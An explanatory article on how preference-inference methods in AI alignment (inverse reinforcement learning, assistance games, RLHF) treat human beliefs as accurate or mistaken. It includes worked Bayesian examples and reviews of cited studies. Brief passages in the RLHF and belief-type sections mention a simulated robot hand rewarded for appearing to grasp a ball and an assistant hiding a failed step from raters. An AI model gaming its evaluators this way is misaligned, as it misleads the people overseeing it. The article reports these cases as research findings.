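# How AI alignment frameworks model human beliefs: accurate or mistaken, fixed or changing during discussion

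## Why a choice reveals a preference only together with a belief

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. Much of it depends on preference inference, which means working out what a person wants from their choices, instructions or ratings. Researchers turned to inference because it has proved very hard to write down a person's goals completely enough for a machine to pursue them.

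Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goals that would explain observed behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a model of what people like to people's comparisons of an AI's behaviour, then train the AI on that model. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems aligned with RLHF or its variants. In an assistance game, a human and an AI work towards the same goals, but only the human knows what the goals are.

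All of these rest on reasoning that people use every day. In an example from *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, a colleague walks three blocks to a fancy café although the office has a free coffee machine, and an onlooker concludes that the colleague cares a good deal about coffee. That conclusion depends on whether the colleague knows about the machine, which the onlooker did not see. If the colleague started work this morning and nobody has mentioned the machine, the walk shows only a wish for coffee of some kind.

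### Beliefs, preferences and choices

In the 1930s the economist Paul Samuelson tried to rid economics of talk about inner states by tying preference to choice. According to his "revealed preference" theory, someone who takes x when they could have had y reveals that they like x at least as much as y. The philosopher Daniel Hausman rejects this theory. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2023) argues that preferences and beliefs cause choices only jointly, so nobody can infer a preference from a choice without information about beliefs.

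*Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the economic theory of choice, discusses the textbook case of Romeo. He finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison, not knowing that she has drunk a potion that simulates death. He could in fact have eloped with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to eloping with Juliet, which is absurd.

According to the chapter, economists could not do their work if "preference" were only a technical term for whatever ranking fits the choices, as a defender of the theory might claim. For example, shares in private prisons rose sharply when Donald Trump won the presidency, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing those prisons. To explain the rise, economists have to cite what investors believed as well as their wish for higher returns. The technical definition is even less suitable for a system meant to help people.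 An assistant that served Romeo's "revealed" preference would give him the poison, even though he chooses it only because he wrongly believes Juliet is dead.

Beliefs concern which states of the world are probable, and desires concern which are valuable (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020, *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*). Research on preference inference represents both numerically. A belief is a probability distribution over states of the world, where a state is a description of everything relevant to the choice. The new colleague might give a probability of 0.1 to "the office has a free machine" and 0.9 to "it has none". A reward function describes what a person wants by giving a numerical value to each situation or action. The return is the total reward of a whole course of events.

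For a single choice, the two combine into an expected value:

EV(a) = Σ b(s) · R(s, a)

Here a is an action, b(s) is the probability the person assigns to state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking a in that state. The sum runs over all the states the person considers possible. An onlooker sees the action and wants to know R, but the person's expected values also depend on b.

A human and an AI with identical tastes may still decide differently if they hold different beliefs about the world. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises this as a difficulty for assistance games.

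If a person knows all the relevant facts, b assigns probability 1 to the true state. The expected value of an action is then its reward in the real world, and b drops out. Economists' simplest model of choice assumes this complete knowledge, so it need not mention beliefs. In preference inference, the accurate-belief assumption likewise lets an AI interpret a person's choices using the actual facts instead of a separate model of their beliefs.

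### The softmax choice rule

People do not always take the option that looks best to them. They slip, hurry, or ignore small differences. Many frameworks allow for this with the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an option proportional to the exponential of its expected value:

P(a) = exp(β · EV(a)) / Σ exp(β · EV(a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over all the options a′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The parameter β sets how closely choices follow expected value. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit they always take the option that looks best. With two options the rule takes a simpler form, which *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* uses to estimate people's social preferences from their choices:

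P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [EV(left) − EV(right)]))

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two values. With β = 2, the better-looking option has a probability of 0.88 if the values differ by 1 and 0.73 if they differ by one half. If the values are equal, each option has a probability of 0.50.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the usual justifications for the rule. It satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of choosing between two options do not depend on the other options available. Under certain constraints imposed by observed behaviour, it is also the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that adds the fewest further assumptions. Neither argument rules out alternatives. Marketing researchers often use random-utility models instead, in which a random error shifts the value of each option and the person then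 chooses the option with the highest resulting value.

β measures how reliably a person's choices follow from their beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes it as a measure of how rational the person is, which could be misread as covering the accuracy of their beliefs. Someone with a very high β and a false belief will take the wrong option almost every time. This is why Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, object to treating all error as random noise. They argue that people depart from optimal choice systematically, and that an observer who ignores this may conclude that a person does not want an option when they merely keep failing to choose it.

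### From the choice back to the preference

The softmax rule runs from preferences to choices. Inference has to run the other way, and Bayes' rule reverses the direction:

P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R) · P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability that the observer gives to a reward function before seeing the choice. P(a | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that reward function would choose a, which the softmax rule gives. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate reward function, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The results are the posterior, the probabilities that the observer should give to the reward functions after seeing the choice.

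Children seem to reason in a broadly similar way. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* reviews research indicating that by about 18 months they recognise that other people's preferences can differ from their own. *The Child as Econometrician* reports that a Bayesian model with simple assumptions about how preferences relate to choices matches children's judgements across a range of experiments.

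The likelihood conceals a belief, because the softmax rule needs expected values and expected values need b. With the belief written out, and with beliefs and preferences independent in the prior, Bayes' rule becomes:

P(R, b | a) ∝ P(a | R, b) · P(R) · P(b)

An observer who wants to infer only the preference sums the posterior over all the beliefs the person might hold. Evans and colleagues make an inference of this kind, treating the person's noise level and impatience as unknown too. Assuming that the person's beliefs are accurate makes this sum unnecessary. For example, the derivation in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) begins with a joint inference about an agent's goal and beliefs, then sets the belief equal to the true state, which removes the belief from the formula.

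### A worked example with two boxes

A person chooses between two closed boxes. The left box holds an apple and the right box holds a banana. The person's preferred fruit is worth 1 to them and the other fruit 0, and β is 2. An AI knows what is in each box and initially thinks the person is equally likely to prefer apples or bananas. The person takes the left box.

If the AI assumes accurate beliefs, it reasons that someone who prefers apples would take the left box with probability 0.88, and someone who prefers bananas with probability 0.12. Bayes' rule gives

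P(apples | left) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

Suppose instead that the AI assigns a 50% chance that the person has the two boxes' contents mixed up. Someone who prefers apples then takes the left box with probability 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.50. Someone who prefers bananas takes it with the same probability, so the choice provides no evidence about the person's preference and the posterior stays at 0.50.

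At a 90% chance of a mix-up the evidence points the other way. The AI has four combinations of preference and belief to consider:

| Preference | Belief about the boxes | Prior | Chance of taking left | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples | Correct | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| Apples | Wrong way round | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Bananas | Correct | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Bananas | Wrong way round | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

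The two rows for apples add up to 0.20. Most of the probability is now on the hypothesis that the person wants the banana and reaches for the box where they think it is.

The person did the same thing in every case, but changing only the AI's assumption about their belief lowered the probability that they prefer apples from 0.88 to 0.20. Random noise cannot reverse the conclusion in this way, because under accurate beliefs a lower β moves the posterior towards 0.50 but never below it. A probable mistake can move it below 0.50. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that if a model doesn't allow for mistaken beliefs, a person who fails at a task because of one will look like someone who wanted to fail. In the example, an AI that wrongly assumes accurate beliefs would bring apples to somebody who wants bananas.

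The 90% in this calculation describes the AI's uncertainty about what the person believes, while the person is sure of the contents, rightly or wrongly. The result would be different if the person were unsure and gave a probability of 0.9 to the contents being the other way round. If they preferred apples, the left box would be worth 0.1 to them and the right box 0.9. They would take the left box with probability 0.17, and the posterior for apples would be 0.17 instead of 0.20. The difference is small here, but a model has to specify whose uncertainty it describes.

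Knowing a person's tastes can also reveal a mistaken belief. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, imagines a shopper, Ben, who picks up a can of anchovies. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. If the AI already knows that Ben hates anchovies, it has reason to think he chose by mistake. The boxes example shows the same effect in numbers. If the prior probability that the person prefers apples is 0.1 and the chance of a mix-up is 50%, seeing them take the left box raises the probability of a mix-up to 0.80 and leaves the probability that they prefer apples at 0.10. Both inferences depend on prior knowledge of the person's tastes. Without some such assumption, choices alone cannot in general separate beliefs from preferences.

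### What frameworks have to decide about beliefs

The part of a framework that specifies what the person takes to be true, as distinct from what is true, is its belief model. Belief models differ on two questions:

- May the person's beliefs be wrong?
- May the beliefs change while the AI observes the person or talks with them?

*A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children* describes two models from earlier psychology research on how children understand other minds. A "copy theorist" assumes that other people's beliefs depend only on the real state of the world, while a "perspective theorist" assumes that they also depend on what those people have been able to see. Only the perspective theorist can represent someone else's false belief. An AI that assumes people's beliefs are accurate has the same limitation as the copy theorist.

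A framework can treat a person's beliefs as mistaken but fixed. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a user has a wrong and unchanging idea of how a machine responds to the controls, as might an operator who still finds a robot arm unintuitive after practising with it. By contrast, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who act poorly at first and improve with experience. In one of their models, the person's estimate of the rewards gets closer to the true rewards over time.

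What the belief is about matters too, because different mistakes leave different traces in behaviour.

- The present situation. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a noodle shop is closed and a passer-by may not know it. If they think it is open, a route towards it suggests that they like noodles. If they know that it is closed, the route carries no information about how much they like them.
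- How the world works. Reddy and colleagues point out that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia when they judge how a projectile will move. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid quickly. They approve of a move away from the treasure if they believe that the grid wraps around, so that the robot would reappear on the far side.
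- What the AI has done or can do. Lang and Forré recall an early experiment in which evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand. The hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, but the evaluators believed that it was grasping the ball and rewarded it. Beliefs about abilities matter in a similar way: someone who thinks that an assistant cannot book trains will not ask it to, however much they want a ticket.
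- The person's own tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the case of a film viewer who tries several genres before finding that they like thrillers most. Their early choices reflect a guess about their own reward function.

Someone building such a system first has to decide whether to assume that the person's beliefs are accurate. If not, the builder has to decide which mistakes to model and whether the available data are enough to distinguish a mistaken belief from an unusual taste. The builder then has to consider how beliefs change, first when the person learns by acting and then when the person learns from talking with the AI, whose answers may mislead. Finally, the builder has to decide which beliefs should count when the AI acts on the person's behalf.

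## Assuming that the person's beliefs are accurate

The standard forms of inverse reinforcement learning, the assistance game and RLHF all assume that the person's beliefs are accurate, each in a different part of its mathematics.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning usually describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward function and transition probabilities. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

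Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), asked which reward functions would make an observed policy optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. If the person takes action a₁ in state s, then for every alternative a:

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) · V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′)

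V(s′) is the discounted reward the person can expect from state s′ onwards. The chosen action must therefore lead to states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any alternative would lead to.

The method assumes that people's beliefs are accurate because it uses the true probabilities, P, both in the condition and in calculating V, whereas people plan with the probabilities they believe to be true.

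For example, suppose a commuter values arriving on time at 1 and takes the train. The train is punctual on 60% of days and the bus on 90%. An observer who assumes the commuter knows these figures concludes that the commuter must like the train itself better than the bus, by at least 0.3, to make up for the delays. But if the commuter believes the train is punctual on 95% of days, the same choice makes sense even for someone who slightly prefers buses.

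Later methods allow for noisy choices but keep the true probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), calculate a probability distribution over reward functions from an expert's behaviour, "given the dynamics of the system". In the softmax version, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

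Q replaces the EV used for a single choice. A lower β makes the commuter's choices more random, but the commuter still plans with the real timetable.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the assistance game as a game between a human H and a robot R:

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

- S is the set of world states.
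- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of the next state after both have acted.
- Θ is the set of possible reward parameters. One of them, θ, describes what the human wants.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which both players receive.
- P₀ is the probability distribution from which the game draws the initial state and θ.
- γ is the discount factor.

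The human observes θ at the start and the robot does not. At each step both players see the current state, choose their actions and observe what the other did.

Under this definition, the human has nothing to be wrong about. The human sees the true state and knows both their own reward function and how actions change the world. Both players also know P₀, so the human knows the robot's initial beliefs about what they want.

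The robot is the only player whose beliefs about θ change. Its belief b(θ) starts from P₀, and Bayes' rule updates it after each human action:

b′(θ) ∝ P(aᴴ | s, b, θ) · b(θ)

The assumption makes the game much easier to solve. When two cooperating agents each have private information, planning for both is extremely hard in general, because each agent's whole history of observations may matter. In an assistance game, only θ is private, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the game therefore reduces to a single-agent planning problem with |S| · |Θ| hidden states.

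With 100 world states and 10 possible reward parameters, there are 1,000 hidden states. If the person might also hold any one of 20 fixed beliefs about the world, a planner that tracked every combination would need 20,000 hidden states. If those beliefs could change, the planner would also need a model of how they change.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses the fact that the human is "a full information agent" to cut the complexity by a further exponential factor. The method also works for humans who are not perfectly rational, but it still assumes that they have full information.

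The human has a reason to teach the robot because the human knows something the robot doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. At θ = 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02 together. One of each is worth only 1.00, but it lets the robot infer that the human values the two about equally. The robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9.

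This works only if the human correctly predicts how the robot will interpret the mixed pair. The solution therefore requires the human to have accurate beliefs about the robot as well as about the world.

### Comparisons in RLHF

Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), had a human overseer compare short sequences of observations and actions. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, write the standard model for complete sequences of states, x and y:

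P(x ≻ y) = σ(β · [G(x) − G(y)]), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

P(x ≻ y) is the probability that the rater prefers x, and G is the return. This is the softmax rule for two options, with returns in place of expected values.

The formula assumes accurate beliefs by using G(x), the return of what really happened. For a rater's choices to follow the formula, the rater must have seen or correctly worked out everything that affects the return. If an assistant fails at a step and hides the failure, the rater still marks it down under the formula. Lang and colleagues note that ChatGPT users rate its answers without seeing the web pages it read, and they analyse raters who see only part of what happened.

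### What comparisons settle when raters see everything

A reward or return function is identifiable if, under the model's assumptions, unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of the reward function different kinds of feedback can determine. Their results imply that softmax comparisons of complete sequences identify the return function up to an additive constant.

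The reason is that σ never gives the same probability for two different inputs, so the formula can run backwards:

G(x) − G(y) = (1/β) · ln[P(x ≻ y) / (1 − P(x ≻ y))]

Suppose that β is 2 and that raters prefer sequence A to B 88% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. By the formula, A's return is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 0.5 higher than C's. If C's return is 0, B's is 0.5 and A's is 1.5. If C's return is 10, B's is 10.5 and A's is 11.5. The raters' comparisons can't distinguish these cases, because adding the same constant to every return doesn't change the differences.

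The constant doesn't change which policy is best, because adding 10 to every return adds 10 to the expected return of every policy. Under these assumptions, comparisons are therefore enough to determine what the AI should do.

They do not settle the reward for each step. An AI could receive an extra reward on entering a room and lose it again on leaving, and the total would not change. In general, suppose that each step from s to s′ earns the additional reward

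γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function of the state. Over an infinite sequence the terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state. If Φ has the same value in every possible initial state, the return of every sequence shifts by the same constant. Skalse and colleagues prove that such changes, together with arbitrary changes to the reward for steps that can never occur, are the only ones that these comparisons leave open.

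Besides accurate beliefs, the result assumes unlimited data and a known β. If β is unknown, the choices determine only β · G, so the scale of the returns also cannot be determined.

It also depends on the exact form of the noise. A rater who never made mistakes would provide less information, because always preferring A to B reveals the order but not the size of the difference. An AI needs to know the size of the differences when outcomes are uncertain. If A, B and C have returns of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, an even chance of A or C is worth 0.75, which is better than a certain B. If B's return is 1.2 instead, the order is the same but the certain B is better.

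Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real people rarely fit the softmax model exactly. Mistaken beliefs cause a separate problem, because running the formula backwards recovers differences between the returns that raters think they are comparing. We can treat these as differences between the actual returns only if we assume that the raters' beliefs are accurate. If the raters were misinformed, the calculation would still produce a result, and nothing in that result would reveal the error.

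Some errors are harmless. A rater who overestimates every sequence by the same amount makes the same comparisons as a well-informed one, because the overestimate cancels out.

Demonstrations give less information about a person's rewards than comparisons do, even when the person knows the true transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to rain or sunshine with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 2 for sunshine and 0 for rain. Both average 1, so they produce the same behaviour. If the AI later acts where the sun shines 90% of the time, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from demonstrations may be almost completely unconstrained wherever the transition probabilities differ from those in the original environment. Their proof applies to rewards that depend on the outcome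 of an action as well as the action itself.

### Teaching a robot that expects to be taught

Recent work on assistance games still relies on a well-informed human. One line of this work builds on the teaching in the paperclip example. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a pedagogic human, who considers how each action will change the robot's belief, and a pragmatic robot, which assumes the human is doing this when it interprets their actions.

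In the cooking example, the human wants soup but the robot initially expects salad, so the human waits instead of adding spinach. A pragmatic robot infers that the human wants soup, since somebody who wanted salad would have added the spinach. With four recipes and β = 5, the pair cooked the right one 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human acted as if alone and the robot used ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. These figures come from calculations with modelled humans who behaved as the theory required.

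*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, July 2026) shows how this kind of reasoning can reveal the human's goal in a single step. In the paper's example, one block is stacked on another. The human places a third block, and the robot places a fourth. The human wants either both new blocks at the side (the "side goal") or one at the side and one on top (the "mixed goal").

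A person working alone towards the side goal would have to place a block at the side. With the mixed goal they could start with either position, so they would choose the side half the time. Let b be the robot's initial probability for the side goal. If the human places a block at the side, a robot that assumes they act as if alone updates to

b / (b + ½ · (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is 0.2, the result is only 0.33, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human places a block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also gives the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an "inference ceiling", because assuming a more rational human cannot raise it.

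A pragmatic robot reasons that a human with the mixed goal would have placed a block on top, since that would have made the goal clear. It therefore infers the side goal from a block at the side, and becomes certain of it as the modelled human approaches perfect rationality. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty for the human. Computing time then grows only in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and robot actions.

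The human in this model knows the goal, sees the blocks, and knows both the robot's initial belief and how the robot interprets their actions. This last piece of knowledge matters a great deal. Suppose that b is 0.2 and a person with the mixed goal places a block at the side because they don't know about the signal. The pragmatic robot adds another block at the side and builds the wrong shape, while the ordinary robot puts its block on top and builds the right one.

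Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention earlier doubts about how sensitive pragmatic robots are to such modelling errors. They reply that a pragmatic robot responds more to human actions and so gives people more control, whether or not the model is accurate. This argument is good when users know the signals or can learn them, but it doesn't help the person in this example.

### Learning to coordinate over many rounds

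*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) drops the requirement that the two players understand each other from the start. Instead, a human and an assistant play repeatedly and learn to coordinate. In each round, the human observes the current θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. The human's preferences may differ from round to round, as long as their sequence does not depend on how the players act.

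Even a small game of this kind, with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, has 5¹⁵ pairs of strategies, or about 30 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward of the best pair, minus a shortfall whose average per round approaches zero as play continues. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction unless two classes of computational problems, RP and NP, are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

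The human's half of the method depends on accurate beliefs. Because the human knows θ and the reward function, they can calculate after each round what every other pair of actions would have earned. The assistant learns only the reward for the actions the two of them took. A human who misjudged the rewards would work out the wrong strategy and teach it to the assistant.

### Whose belief a paper means

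In research on assistance games, "belief" often means the robot's belief about what the human wants. A paper can therefore have "belief" in its title and still assume that the human is right about the world.

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the robot's belief about the human's preference, b_R, from the human's estimate of that belief, b_H(b_R). Fisac and colleagues had assumed that the human could work out b_R, treating any errors as noise. Li and colleagues find this unrealistic, so in their model the human estimates b_R from the robot's behaviour. The modelled human keeps a set of candidates for b_R and gives more weight to those that best explain what the robot has just done.

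This human can be wrong about the robot and can correct the mistake, but they still know their own preference and see the true state of the world. The method therefore could not represent someone who thinks a closed shop is open. Li and colleagues make an even more optimistic assumption in the robot's own calculations, where they replace b_H(b_R) with b_R on the grounds that the two will eventually agree. As a result, the robot plans as if the human already knew what it thinks.

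### When the assumption is reasonable

The accurate-belief assumption is most plausible when a person has done a task many times, sees the results soon afterwards and can observe everything that affects them. Someone choosing between two breakfasts they have often eaten meets these conditions, as does a rater comparing two short answers to a question they could answer themselves. Developers can sometimes create these conditions by letting people practise before collecting data from them, although practice does not always correct a mistaken belief.

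People need to be right only about what affects their choice. A commuter deciding whether to take the train can be wrong about who owns the railway, but not about how often the train is late.

Several signs suggest that the assumption has failed:

- People change their choices when they receive new information, although their options remain the same. Raters might reverse their verdict on a piece of software after reading its error log.
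- Their mistakes keep going in the same direction, as when a commuter takes the late train every morning.
- Their actions are improbable under every reward function that the AI considers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such actions out of their analysis, noting that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and not act.
- The best-fitting β is much lower in one kind of situation than in others. The person may be choosing consistently there, but on the basis of a belief that the model leaves out.
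- The person complains about, or tries to undo, results that the inferred reward function ranks highly.

Each of these signs can have another cause. Haste also lowers β, and an error log may reveal a fault that raters had never thought to care about. A developer who sees several of the signs together has good reason to add a separate term for the person's beliefs to the model.

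## Modelling mistaken beliefs about the world

A person can be wrong about the state of the world, such as whether a shop is open, or about the effects of their own actions, such as how a spacecraft responds to its thrusters. Researchers model the first kind of mistake by replacing the true state with the person's belief about it, and the second by replacing the true transition probabilities with the ones the person has in mind. They developed a method for each between 2016 and 2018, and researchers have recently begun to explain where the mistaken beliefs come from.

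### Five unknowns in one person

Evans and colleagues describe a person by five quantities, none of which the observer knows at the start:

- a belief b about the state of the world
- a reward function R
- a type of discounting, which is "none", "naive" or "sophisticated"
- a discount rate k
- the softmax parameter β.

The model includes discounting because impatience can look like a mistaken belief. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away counts for 1 / (1 + k·d) of its full value. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

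A naive person does not foresee this change of mind. A sophisticated person does, and may take a detour to avoid a temptation.

The person chooses by the softmax rule, and the expected value now depends on the delay d as well as on their belief:

EV(a; b, d) = Σ b(s) · [R(s, a) / (1 + k·d) + the value expected from later actions]

The naive person calculates the later value as if their future self will discount as they do today, while the sophisticated person knows that each future self will treat its own moment as the present.

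Beliefs also respond to what the person sees. After an observation o, the new belief is

b′(s) ∝ b(s) · P(o | s)

so somebody who reaches a locked door stops believing that the shop is open.

The observer then applies Bayes' rule to all five unknowns at once:

P(b, R, type, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | b, R, type, k, β) · P(b, R, type, k, β)

Evans and colleagues gave every value within set limits the same prior probability and had a computer go through a grid of possible combinations. The developer must supply these limits, a map of the world and the rule for how the person learns from observations.

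### The closed noodle shop

The example is set in a small town with a vegetarian café, two branches of a doughnut shop and a noodle shop. The shortest route to the café passes a doughnut shop. A walker takes a longer route past the noodle shop, which is closed, and eats at the café. They may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open, or wanted to avoid the doughnuts, or wandered there by chance.

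Some invented numbers show how little the path does to decide between the first two explanations. Suppose that a meal at the café is worth 1, and that noodles are worth 2 to people who like them and 0 to everyone else. The short way costs 0.1 in effort and the long way 0.4. A person who cannot resist doughnuts would end up eating them on the short way, and values that outcome in advance at only 0.2. If β is 5, the softmax rule gives:

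| Explanation | Value of long way | Value of short way | Chance of taking long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes noodles, thinks the shop is open | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Likes noodles, knows the shop is closed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Does not like noodles | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Does not like noodles, avoids doughnuts | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

Liking noodles makes no difference if the walker knows the shop is closed. The first and last rows are nearly equal, so an observer who thought the two explanations equally likely would still think so after seeing the walk.

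A second walk would help distinguish the two explanations. The noodle lover, who has now seen that the shop is closed, would take the long way again with probability 0.18, while the person avoiding doughnuts would take it with probability 0.92. If the walker takes the long way both times, the two walks together favour the temptation explanation by about five to one. This inference is possible only because the model specifies how the walker's belief changes on finding the shop closed.

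### How people explained the same walks

Evans and colleagues had no walkers whose real preferences they could check, so they asked people to interpret the walks, reasoning that people are good at working out what others want in familiar settings.

In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the town and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. One group then saw the long walk. The other saw the walker set off on the short route to the café but stop for doughnuts. Both groups rated several explanations from 1 to 3. The first group rated avoiding temptation highest, and the second rated giving in to it highest.

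The second experiment left open whether the walker's beliefs were accurate, and it showed participants no earlier trips. Thirty-one people explained the doughnut walk in their own words, and 40 did the same for the long walk. Many now mentioned mistaken beliefs. One wrote that the walker had headed for the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the café. For each walk, the three most common types of explanation were also the three that scored highest in the model.

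Both the model and people rated false beliefs and simple preferences as more likely explanations than temptation. The model ranks temptation lower because temptation explains the walks only within a narrow range of parameter values. A walker who stops for doughnuts on the way to the café must like the café enough to set out for it, but not enough to walk past the doughnuts. Bayes' rule averages over all the parameter values an explanation allows, so an explanation that works for only a few of them gets a low score.

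The third experiment was about discounting alone. A walker ate doughnuts on two trips out of three, and 50 people judged which place the walker really preferred. The model gave the café a 59% probability of being the favourite, and 54% of the judges chose it, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly divided. The result still counts against the simple rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, which would have led nearly everyone to say doughnuts.

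Agreement with human judges shows that the model interprets behaviour roughly as people do. But people misjudge one another, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities for further work.

### The food trucks

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), a larger test from cognitive science, studied how people infer what somebody wants and believes from how they move. Its model, Bayesian theory of mind, also represents what the person can see.

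In the paper's main example, a student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, which has two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean food.

Most people conclude that he wanted Mexican food and hoped to find it behind the building, but the Mexican truck is not on campus that day. The detour would have been pointless if he had known what was in the far spot, so an observer who assumes his beliefs are accurate can explain it only as noise.

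The model represents the student's problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a Markov decision process in which the person sees only part of the state and keeps a belief about the rest. For a single action a, the inference is

P(b₀, b₁, o, R, s | a) ∝ P(a | b₁, R) · P(b₁ | o, b₀) · P(o | s) · P(b₀, R, s)

Reading from the right:

- P(b₀, R, s) is the prior over the student's initial belief, his tastes and the real situation.
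- P(o | s) says what he can see from where he stands, which depends on the buildings.
- P(b₁ | o, b₀) says how that sight changes his belief.
- P(a | b₁, R) is the softmax rule, applied to the new belief.

Every step also carries a small penalty. Without it, a long detour would be weak evidence of how much the student hoped to find at the end.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched short animations and rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first believed about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with the predictions of their model and three simpler ones. One assumed that the student knew the whole situation, another assumed that he didn't mind how far he walked, and the third used only cues such as movement towards a truck.

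The second experiment reversed the problem. The 176 participants knew how the person ranked three food carts but could not see where the carts stood, and had to work out the locations from the person's path. Suppose the person looks north, walks west, then returns to the north cart and eats there. The north cart cannot be the favourite, or the person would have stayed. If the favourite were in the east, the person would have gone on to look for it. The favourite must therefore be in the west and closed, and the second choice must be in the north.

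The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is none:

| Model | What the person likes | What the person believed | Where the carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Accurate beliefs assumed | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

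A model that assumes accurate beliefs was bound to fail at predicting judgements about beliefs. More important for preference inference, it also did worse at predicting judgements about what the student liked. So even a developer who cares only about preferences has a reason to model beliefs.

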